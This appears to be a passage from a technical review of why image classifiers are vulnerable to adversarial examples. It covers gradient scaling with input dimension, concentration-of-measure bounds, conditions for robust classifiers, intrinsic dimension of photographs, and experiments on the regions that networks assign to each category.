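The third step is to find how fast g shrinks when a network starts training. Engineers usually set the starting weights of ReLU networks by He initialisation, which draws each weight at random with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU, which sets about half of its inputs to zero.

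The rate at which an output f changes with one pixel value is a sum over all the paths through the network from that pixel to f. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it lets the signal through, and zero otherwise. When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the products of two different paths average to zero, leaving only the square of each path. Each neuron on a path multiplies that square by 2/n for the weight and by 1/2 for the chance that the ReLU is open, or 1/n in total. In a fully connected network with k hidden layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_k neurons, each pixel has n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k paths to the output, so

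$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]=n_1n_2\cdots n_k\times\frac{1}{d\,n_1n_2\cdots n_k}=\frac1d$$

The sizes of the hidden layers cancel, so a typical rate depends only on the input dimension d and is 1/√d, as for the single neuron. The same holds for the loss, whose gradient is a weighted sum of the output gradients, with weights that depend on the network's predicted probabilities.

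The last step puts this value of g into the formula for the damage, which becomes ε_∞ × d × 1/√d = ε_∞√d.

A neuron in a convolutional layer may have only 27 inputs, so its weights are much larger, but each pixel also has far fewer paths to the output. We can see that these effects balance by considering a walk backwards through the network from the output, choosing one of each neuron's inputs at random. The chance of taking a particular path is the product of 1/n over its neurons, which is the same as that path's contribution above. The mean squared rate for a pixel is therefore the chance that the walk ends there. These chances add up to 1 across all pixels, so if all pixels are equally likely, each has a chance of 1/d. Convolutional networks meet this condition except near the edges of the picture. They can also meet it with strides, provided the stride divides the layer's size.

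The mean squared rates add up to 1, so the L2 norm of an output's gradient is about 1 at any image size. To first order, the most that a perturbation of fixed L2 norm could change the output would therefore be about the same for a small image as for a large one. It grows with √d only when the size of the change to each pixel value is fixed.

The proof depends on assumptions that real networks meet to different degrees:

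- The weights are random and independent between layers. This is true at the start of training but not afterwards.
- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, whatever the weights. This is usually a good approximation at the start.
- There are no residual connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. ResNet-50 has them, so the theorem does not cover it, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues think the principles extend to such networks.
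- There is no average pooling, which gives each of its n inputs a fixed weight of 1/n, much smaller than a random weight of about 1/√n.

A separate theorem covers average pooling. Each pooling step that averages *a* values divides the gradient by √*a*, so if a network uses only average pooling to reduce each feature map to one value, its gradient should not depend on image size. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks with strides or max pooling and about equally accurate. But they were still more vulnerable than the theorem predicts, and their gradients were about ten times as large after training as before.

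Starting with smaller weights would not work, because in a deep network the signal would fade from layer to layer until training became impossible.

The largest gap in the argument is that the proof does not rule out a trained network having weights like those of the bright-or-dark classifier, for which extra pixels do not help the attacker. The theory explains why a network's gradients are large before training, but only experiments can show whether they stay large. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the growth with √d persisted after ordinary training but faded under strong adversarial training.

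### Networks with random weights

A large rise in the loss does not by itself prove that the classifier's answer changes, but for networks with random weights, several theorems prove that a small perturbation can change it. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step with an L2 length of roughly ‖x‖/√d is enough to change the answer of a random two-layer network, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the input. Other researchers proved similar results for deeper fully connected networks.

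The quantity ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value. When it is 0.5, the theorem gives an L2 distance of about 0.5, up to a constant. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, alters each value by 0.009, or a little over two 8-bit steps. Over a 224×224 colour image, it alters each value by a third of a step.

Convolutional networks were harder to analyse because their weights repeat across positions. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, used a symmetry of the first layer. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position doesn't change the probability that a random network gives any particular set of answers. A geometric theorem about rotations then implies that a slightly rotated copy of the input gets the other answer. But the distance shrinks with the square root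 of the number of channels per position, rather than of d. With only a few channels, as in a colour picture, the guaranteed distance is greater than ‖x‖, so the guarantee is useless. The proof also doesn't show how to find the change.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, removed both limitations. They prove that, with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights, a single gradient step switches the answer of a convolutional network at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is now the full input dimension. The result applies to inputs where most values are well away from zero. A simplified version of the proof, which follows the gradient continuously, combines three facts that hold with high probability:

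1. The network's output is no larger than some constant a, and its sign gives the answer.
2. The L2 norm of the output's gradient at x is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's norm therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that distance. Moving along the gradient for a length of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. The distance depends on a and C but not on d, whereas ‖x‖ grows as √d.

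No result of this kind could guarantee a much smaller distance. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to x, so even a single neuron with random weights typically has a boundary about ‖x‖/√d from x.

The theorem's assumptions match practical networks only loosely. It assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it. The number of channels must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, and must not grow much between layers. Many networks, however, expand the three channels of a colour picture to 64 in the first layer.

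These theorems show that a network can be fragile before any training, so fragility need not come from bad training data. But a random network's outputs are meaningless, and nothing keeps its decision boundary away from photographs. Training moves the boundary, and the theorems do not cover where it ends up.

### Concentration of measure

The geometric argument is based on concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for almost all points to lie close to any large set. The argument doesn't depend on how a classifier works.

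A sphere of radius 1 gives the standard example. Take one hemisphere, which covers half the surface, and add every point within a distance of 0.1 along the surface. In three dimensions, this raises the covered share from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions it raises it to more than 99.9999%. The reason is that the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With n coordinates, each is typically about 1/√n, or 0.018 for n = 3,072, so nearly every point lies within a few hundredths of the hemisphere's edge. The share left uncovered after expanding a hemisphere by ε is at most

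$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

A hemisphere is the best case for a defender. Any other set that covers half the sphere expands at least as fast as a hemisphere, by the isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier gives the label "cat" to half the sphere or less, the points with other labels cover at least half. Expanding that set by 0.1 covers nearly the whole sphere, so almost every point labelled "cat" has a point with a different label within 0.1, whatever the shape of the boundary.

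Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on an artificial task with two categories of points in 500 dimensions. One category lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by following the gradient while staying on the same sphere, so that every point they reached still belonged to its original category. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors when the task had fewer than 100 dimensions.

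Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit for this task that applies to every classifier. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ in the upper tail of a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. Doubling that to 0.46 would take an error rate of about one in 10 to the power 25. In tests of three architectures with varying amounts of training data, the measured distances were close to this limit. The networks' errors were about as far from typical points as geometry allows, so only a lower error rate would have helped much.

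This does not make adversarial examples inevitable, even on the spheres. A program that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors, and no change shorter than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose neurons square their inputs, so that its boundary is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). With unlimited data, it learned a perfect boundary. With a million examples, it still had adversarial examples, because the ellipsoid had the wrong width along most of its 500 axes. It nevertheless made no errors on 20 million test points, because the wrong widths average out for a typical point. High dimension makes it easy for a classifier to be almost perfect with the wrong boundary, but a correct classifier is still possible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust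 method for the spheres, which links points that lie within a fixed distance of each other. Copying the label of the nearest known point fails on the outer sphere, where most points are closer to points on the inner sphere than to each other.

### A limit for every classifier on the cube

Images are not points on a sphere. With intensities from 0 to 1, pixel space is a cube with d dimensions and a volume of 1. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a corresponding result for the cube. It concerns any category to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, which must be true of every category except perhaps one. Let U be the category's peak density, a measure of how tightly its images crowd together. The probability that a random image from the category is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance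 of ε is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The 2018 paper prints 2π in the exponent, but its own preceding inequality gives π.)

The proof resembles the one for the sphere. The points with other labels fill at least half the cube. Expanding that set by ε leaves out a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). An image is safe only if it lies in this remaining volume. The density of the category's images there is at most U, so the share of them that are safe is at most U times the volume.

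If two categories each fill half the cube, U is 2, and with ε = 1 the probability is at least 98.6%, although two 32×32 colour images can be up to 55 apart. With U = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%, but this is a less fair example. A density that never exceeds 1 has to be spread evenly over the whole cube, so a classifier that gives the category half the cube misclassifies half of that category's images even before they are changed.

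The formula depends on the dimension d only when the size of the change is expressed as a mean squared error (MSE). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, substitute ε² = d × MSE, which turns the exponent into −πd × MSE. For a fixed U and a fixed MSE, the share of safe images falls exponentially as the image grows.

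The geometric argument also extends to attackers who want a particular wrong label, even if that label's region is much smaller than half the cube. Under mild assumptions about the number of categories and the sizes of their regions, the additional change needed to reach that region becomes negligible as the dimension grows.

The bound is much weaker for L-infinity budgets. The formula is the same, except that ε is now the largest change to any one value. At ε = 8/255 and U = 1, it gives a lower bound of −4 on the probability, which is uninformative. The theorem guarantees a point that is nearby in L2 distance, but that point may differ a lot in a few values rather than slightly in all of them.

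### When images fill only a tiny volume

The main objection to the bound is that U is enormous for real images. If a category's images occupy only a small part of the cube, their density there must be high. With thousands of dimensions, even a slight restriction on the range of each pixel value makes that part very small. If the pixel values of a category of 32×32 colour images were spread evenly over half of their possible range, the category would fill 1/2^3,072 of the cube, so U would be 2^3,072. The bound would then be uninformative for ε below about 26, which is greater than the typical distance of 22.6 between two images of random noise.

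The same calculation can start from a distance instead. A common budget of 8/255 per value is an L2 distance of 1.74 at 32×32. At that distance, the bound is informative for a category spread evenly over a smaller cube only if that cube's sides are at least 99.6% as long as those of the full one. Photographs are much more concentrated than this. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the pictures in each CIFAR-10 category vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, depending on the method. If the pictures lay exactly on a 20-dimensional surface, that surface would have no volume in pixel space and U would be infinite.

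Simon-Gabriel and colleagues raise the same objection, arguing that higher resolution makes neighbouring pixels more alike and so makes the distribution of images more peaked. They think researchers should look for the fault in the classifiers rather than in the images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that real images of a category may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that a network assigns to it. If those images all lie far from the region's boundary, it does not matter that most of the region's volume is near it. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions.

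A version of the geometric argument can survive this objection if it is based on the number of ways images actually vary instead of the number of pixels. Gilmer and colleagues' limit applies to errors on the surface where the data lie, so the surface's dimension is the relevant one. For a classifier with a 5% error rate on a sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.03 in 3,072 dimensions, but at most about 0.37 in 20 dimensions. Photographs do not lie on a sphere, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that geometry does little to force errors close to images if the intrinsic dimension is about 20.

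### Conditions for a robust classifier to exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the objection into theorems about when a robust classifier can exist. They call a category "concentrated" if nearly all its images lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the word "localised" for this, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. In symbols, a category is localised if a share of at least 1 − τ of its images lies in some set S with

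$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-d\varepsilon}$$

where C is a constant, τ is a small allowed error rate, and ε is an L2 budget on a scale where all images fit inside a ball of radius 1.

Localisation is necessary for robustness. If a classifier has an error rate of at most τ under every attack within ε, at least one category must be localised. If all K categories are equally common, all of them must be localised, with Kτ in place of τ. The proof starts from the images that the classifier labels correctly under every such attack, which must lie more than ε from the edge of the region with their label. In high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer removes nearly all of a region's volume. For example, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in 10^140 of its volume. Most of the images must fit into the volume that remains. Pal and colleagues take people's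 fairly robust vision as a sign that natural images are localised.

Localisation alone is not sufficient, because images of cats and dogs could both lie in the same tiny set, and then even an ordinary accurate classifier might not exist. The sufficient condition also requires separation. Each category k must have its own set S_k that contains at least 1 − τ of its images, and at most a share γ of those images may lie within 2ε of the other categories' sets. There is then a classifier with an error rate of at most τ + γ under attack. It gives the label k to every point within ε of S_k and chooses one label where these regions overlap. The factor of 2 leaves room for a margin of ε around each of two neighbouring sets.

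Pal and colleagues give an artificial example in which the earlier bounds do not rule out a robust classifier. On a sphere with many dimensions, the points of one category all lie within 0.1 of a point P and are equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 0.1. The other category is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut through the sphere separates the two, and an attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first category across it. The density of the first category rises to infinity at P, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, which depends on the peak density, gives no information.

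If the first category were instead spread evenly over the same small cap, nearly all its points would lie within 0.01 of the cut, and the same attacker could move almost all of them across it. The space, the regions and the boundary are the same in both cases, so robustness depends on where the images lie within their region, which the number of dimensions alone does not determine.

These theorems prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding one, which may be computationally hard. The networks that engineers train can therefore still be fragile. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that photographs become more localised as resolution rises, yet adversarial examples become easier to make. They leave open whether the cause is the distribution of real images in pixel space or the architecture of the networks.

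## The view that classifiers fail where pixel space holds no real images

If real images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, a robust classifier can exist, but most of the space contains no training examples. Researchers call the thin region where real images lie the data manifold. On this view, training makes a classifier accurate on the manifold but does little to determine its output a short distance away. An attacker can then change the output by moving an image slightly off the manifold, in a direction that real images never vary.

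### Counting the ways in which photographs vary

The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent ways in which they vary. Pictures of a clock with one hand vary only in the angle of the hand, so their intrinsic dimension is 1 at any resolution, even though turning the hand changes many pixel values.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates this number from distances. For each image, it compares the distance r₁ to the closest other image with the distance r₂ to the second closest. If the images vary in s ways, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r to the power s, which implies

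$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>\mu\right)=\mu^{-s}$$

The median ratio is 1.41 when s is 2 but only 1.035 when s is 20. The estimate is too low if there are too few images, and the number of images needed grows exponentially with s.

A second measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along perpendicular directions (the principal axes of the data):

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

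If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 10. The two measures disagree for the clock pictures, which lie along a single curve but have a participation ratio well above 1 because the curve bends through many directions of pixel space.

Salvatore and colleagues used these two measures to estimate that the photographs in each CIFAR-10 category span 10 to 20 dimensions. The participation ratio gave about 10 and the nearest-neighbour method about 20. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) found similar values in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. The local PCA values in the table are the number of principal axes needed to describe a small neighbourhood of images.

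| Images | Input dimension | Local PCA | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, single categories | 3,072 | 7 to 16 | 21.8 to 29.1 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64×64 | 12,288 | 12 | 28.9 |
| The same at 128×128 | 49,152 | 12 | 30.1 |
| The same at 320×320 | 307,200 | 12 | 31.3 |

In the last three rows, the input dimension grows 25-fold while the intrinsic dimension hardly changes. But these methods measure variation at the scale of the distances between photographs, which are usually much larger than the change an attack makes to an image. Fine detail that varies independently from one photograph to the next adds little to those distances, so the methods may miss it.

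A flat subspace needs more dimensions to describe photographs. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. The photographs barely vary in the more than 2,800 remaining directions.

### Weights that training never changes

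A single neuron that answers according to the sign of its weighted total also shows how unused directions can become a weakness. Each gradient step adds some multiple of a training picture to the weights, so after any number of steps

$$w_T=w_0+\sum_i a_i x_i$$

where w₀ holds the random starting weights, the x_i are the training pictures, and the numbers a_i depend on the labels and the errors. If a direction v is perpendicular to every training picture, then v · x_i = 0 for all of them, and

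$$v\cdot w_T=v\cdot w_0$$

Training has not changed the weights in that direction at all.

For example, suppose one corner pixel is black in every training picture. Its value is always 0, so the gradient for its weight is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. An attacker can then change the weighted total by brightening that pixel. Similarly, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, training adjusts the sum of their weights but never the difference, so an attacker can change the total by raising one pixel and lowering the other.

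The leftover weights have no effect on pictures in the same subspace as the training data, so they don't affect the training loss or ordinary test accuracy. But they can be large. Suppose the pictures lie in a flat subspace of 216 dimensions and each of the 3,072 starting weights has variance 1/3,072. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace then has an L2 norm of about √(2,856/3,072), or 0.96. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 can use it to shift the total by 1.68. Whether this changes the classifier's answer depends on how large the total is for real pictures after training.

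Two simple remedies are starting with smaller weights and adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty multiplies the leftover part by a number slightly below 1 at every step.

Real photographs only approximately satisfy the assumption. In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 directions outside the 216 contain the remaining 5% of the variance, so each has on average about 1/250 the variance of one of the 216. Training therefore still changes the weights in those directions, but slowly.

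### Proofs for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace of s dimensions and that training adjusts only the first layer. If k of the neurons are active for a picture, the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the subspace has an L2 norm of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\times\frac{d-s}{d}}$$

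with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of unused directions grows. With half the neurons active and s = 216, this is about 0.48 for a 32×32 colour image.

A large gradient alone does not guarantee an adversarial example, so a second theorem shows how to construct one. The construction starts with the sum of the leftover weights of the neurons that push the output towards the wrong answer, then subtracts those of the neurons that push it towards the right one. Moving a picture far enough in the resulting direction changes the network's answer. The direction is the same for every picture with a given label and reverses for the other label. If the unused directions are a fixed share of all d directions, and the relevant active neurons are a fixed share of all m neurons, the distance needed is at most a constant times the network's output. The length of a typical picture grows as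 √d, so the change becomes small by comparison.

The theorem's conditions are far from practical. It requires at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d) unused directions, so for 32×32 colour images it covers networks with at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this limit a technical limitation of their proof. The constant is also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the required sign, the guaranteed distance is about 47 times the network's output, while two 32×32 colour images can be at most 55 apart.

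Their experiments suggest that the effect occurs in larger networks. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST pictures projected onto 32 dimensions, and divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks perpendicular to the data, but barely changed their robustness to attacks within the 32 dimensions. The leftover weights therefore explain only part of the vulnerability.

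Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover weights are not the main cause even for attacks perpendicular to the data. They rely on Lyu and Li's theorem that, with long enough training, the weights grow without limit and their direction settles on a combination of the training images. The starting weights then become negligible. In practice training stops earlier, so the starting weights may still matter.

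Haldar and colleagues propose a different mechanism. In their model, images form clusters, and those in each cluster share a faint random offset that extends into directions where they otherwise barely vary. A real example might be photographs from one camera whose sensor adds the same faint pattern to each. Because the offset is consistent within a cluster, the network learns to use it to predict the label, and an attacker can add or subtract it.

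They prove that a two-layer network trained to convergence on such data labels typical new pictures correctly but has adversarial examples perpendicular to the manifold. If the total length of the offsets stays fixed relative to the rest of the picture, the L2 size of the attack levels off as d grows. The largest change to any one value falls roughly as 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, because the attacker can spread the same total change over more values. The argument about the number of pixels gives the same rate, but here the extra values add no detail.

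The same reasoning may explain why adversarial training helps. If an attacker can move a training picture in any direction, the altered pictures vary in all d directions, so training on them adjusts weights that training on ordinary pictures would leave unchanged. Haldar and colleagues add that covering so many directions requires far more examples, which would help explain why adversarial training is difficult.

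### Adding empty dimensions on purpose

Haldar and colleagues tested their theory by adding a uniform grey border to MNIST pictures. A border three pixels wide turns a 28×28 picture into a 34×34 one and raises the number of pixels, d, from 784 to 1,156. Distances between pictures stay the same, and the border contains no information about the digit. They trained a convolutional network on each picture size and let the attacker change the border as well as the digit.

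Wider borders made the networks less robust. The L2 change needed to reduce accuracy to a low level shrank and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Robustness to L-infinity attacks also fell on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The L2 result is more informative because a fixed L-infinity budget allows a larger total change when there are more pixels.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, inserted constant pixels between the original ones instead of around them. In their main experiment, they spread each 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture over a 160×160 grid, so that 24 of every 25 pixels were inserted black pixels. They trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged pictures, attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 8/255, and then reset the inserted pixels to black before classification. In the table, AutoAttack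 is a standard collection of strong attacks, and BIM is a simple ten-step gradient attack.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Enlarged pictures | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Enlarged pictures, inserted pixels reset | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% | 60.02% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that almost all of the enlarged network's vulnerability comes from the inserted pixels. The reset shows that these particular attacks depended on those pixels, but it doesn't show that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels, because the attacker did not know about the reset. An adaptive attack would change only the original pixels, and such changes reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero. The BIM column is another reason for caution, since a simple attack left the network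 with much lower accuracy than a stronger collection of attacks did. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a way to study the network's geometry and do not claim it is an unbeatable defence.

The experiment also can't establish that the inserted pixels made the network less robust overall, because the ordinary network was already at 0.01%.

The benefit of the reset depends on how the enlargement factor (5 in the main experiment) relates to the first layer's stride. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after the reset.

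| Enlargement factor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride 2 | 0% | 83% | 36% | 86% | 67% | 80% | 22% | 70% |
| Stride 3 | 70% | 0% | 81% | 88% | 44% | 87% | 87% | 69% |
| Stride 4 | 0% | 84% | 0% | 91% | 81% | 91% | 45% | 90% |

With a stride of 2 and a factor of 2, the network still reached 95.13% accuracy on unaltered images, but resetting the inserted pixels did not restore any accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore does not depend on moving the vulnerability into the inserted pixels.

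This pattern is hard to explain by leftover starting weights. When the stride and the factor are both 2, some weights in each first-layer filter are applied only to inserted black pixels, so only the penalty on large weights changes them during training. Yet the reset fails in this case. With a factor of 5, every filter weight is applied to original pixels at some positions, so training adjusts all of them, and the reset works well. A more likely explanation for the main result is that the trained filters respond to a change in an inserted pixel much as they do to a change in an original one, and there are 24 times as many inserted pixels. The grey borders may work in a similar way, because a convolutional filter applies the same weights to the border and the digit.

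### Mapping the images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. Instead of asking where real cats lie in pixel space, they asked which images a network confidently calls cats. Their "perceptual manifold" for a category is the set of all images to which the network gives that category a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they used the following procedure:

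1. Start from an image of random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the pixel values in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the chosen category.
3. Bring any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back within it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability passes 0.9, and keep the resulting image.

A million samples were collected for a category, and their dimension was measured in two ways. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. The nearest-neighbour estimate gave only a lower bound of 500, because a million samples are far too few in such a large space. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the threshold lowered to 0.8, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a category.

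They found similar results in CLIP, which converts images and captions into vectors and scores how well they match. Some images matched "a photo of a bedroom" more closely than real photographs usually match a simple caption. These images looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. The same was true of the images that matched a string of random letters.

Strictly speaking, every region where the probability is above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions, because a sufficiently small change to an image in any direction keeps its probability above 0.9. The participation ratio instead counts the directions in which the samples spread widely.

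Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this wide must come close to every image, including photographs of other categories. They illustrate the argument with an ellipsoid that extends in s of the d dimensions and has a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{d-s}{6}+\max\left(0,\;\sqrt{\frac{s}{6}}-R\right)^2$$

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, each of which adds 1/6, just as it does between two random images. The second term is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough to reach the point in the remaining directions.

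They drew half-axes between 6 and 30 so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the estimated volume of the standard network's region. With these half-axes, R is about 19, and a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509 from a random image, almost as far as another random image (512). For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a squared distance of about 11, although the paper's text gives about 50.

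Both figures are larger than the squared length of a change of 8/255 to every value, which is about 3. The model therefore shows why a wide region is nearer than a narrow one, but does not by itself explain why attacks at 8/255 succeed. A real attack is easier because it only has to make some wrong category more probable than the right one. The formula also depends on R, so a region with many dimensions can still be far away if it is small.

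If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions that lie farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. As predicted, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance from the starting noise rose from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

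Individual categories fit the pattern too. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and a person could recognise the animals in some samples. But even in robust networks, the directions in which samples varied most overlapped only slightly more than chance with those of real photographs.

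These correlations do not establish that reducing the dimension makes a network robust, because adversarial training might cause both changes. The comparison also uses a fixed threshold of 0.9, although standard networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of at least 0.95 and robust ones typically give them 0.6 to 0.7. This threshold therefore excludes most real photographs from a robust network's region, which could make the region look narrower and more distant than it would at a comparable level of confidence.

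### The effect of starting from noise

Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so the high dimension might come from the starting images rather than the network. For N samples of pure noise in d dimensions, the expected participation ratio is approximately Nd/(N + d). With a million samples, this gives about 3,063 for 32×32 colour images and 130,800 for 224×224 ones, almost exactly the values Salvatore and colleagues report for their two standard networks.

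This is because standard networks require only small changes to the noise images. These images have a total variance of 3,072/12, or 256, around their average. If the procedure moves each one by a squared distance of only a few units, the final samples are still mostly the original noise. Little can then be inferred about the region from their participation ratio, except that the region passes close to nearly every noise image.

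That is still an important weakness, but it means the tests of dimension and distance are not independent. When a network requires larger changes to the noise, the samples can lose more of their original spread, so a greater distance will tend to go with a lower participation ratio.

The controls address this only in part. Robust networks gave ratios near 250 from the same noisy start, so the procedure doesn't always return the dimension of the noise. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the sampling from real photographs and found slightly shorter distances that correlated strongly with the earlier ones, but they didn't compare dimensions in this test. The random-letter caption control doesn't address the problem either, because those samples also started as noise.

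Better support comes from an earlier method that doesn't measure the spread of samples. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training picture outside the target category and chose a random flat slice of pixel space through it. They then searched only that slice for an image that the network would assign to the target category. Two flat regions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least d, the dimension of pixel space, just as a line and a plane generally meet in three-dimensional space. Subtracting the dimension of the smallest slice that reliably reaches the category from d therefore estimates the effective dimension of the category's region.

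For an accurate CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50% probability for any category, which puts each category's region above 3,000 dimensions. Fort and colleagues found that the choice of starting pictures made no difference, so the high dimension is probably not just a product of the noise. However, this method does not limit how far the search can travel, so it does not show that the regions are close to photographs.

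Fort and colleagues found higher-dimensional regions in networks that were more accurate and more resistant to corrupted data, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found lower-dimensional regions in networks that resist adversarial attacks. The two studies measured dimension and robustness differently, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a low dimension is not a general sign of a robust network.

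### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

The main objection to this view is that classifiers also make adversarial errors on the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) confirmed in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but they also found adversarial examples on it. Where they did not know the true manifold, they approximated it with a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to produce realistic pictures from short codes. An attacker can then search among the codes, which keeps every altered picture close to the kind of image the network has learned to make.

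Empty space around the data manifold cannot explain errors on the manifold itself. Gilmer and colleagues found such errors on their two spheres, but none below 100 dimensions, and estimates of the intrinsic dimension of photographs are closer to 20.

One reply is that errors on the manifold are a separate problem, closer to ordinary inaccuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to on-manifold attacks was closely related to accuracy on new images, and that training on these attacks improved that accuracy. For a fixed network design, more training data improved accuracy without reducing robustness to ordinary attacks, which move images off the manifold.

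Haldar and colleagues also distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold attacks. In their theory, the two have comparable L2 sizes, but the largest change per pixel needed for an off-manifold attack shrinks towards zero as the input dimension grows, while the bound for an on-manifold attack does not. They also ran simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions in which the attacker could move in any direction. As they added input dimensions, the on-manifold share of the attack shrank and the attacker relied more on off-manifold directions.

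Salvatore and colleagues argue instead that a category's region can be so wide that it comes close to points both on and off the manifold of real images. On their account, an attack can succeed without leaving that manifold. But a region can come close to a photograph without containing another realistic photograph nearby, and they did not test whether it contains one.

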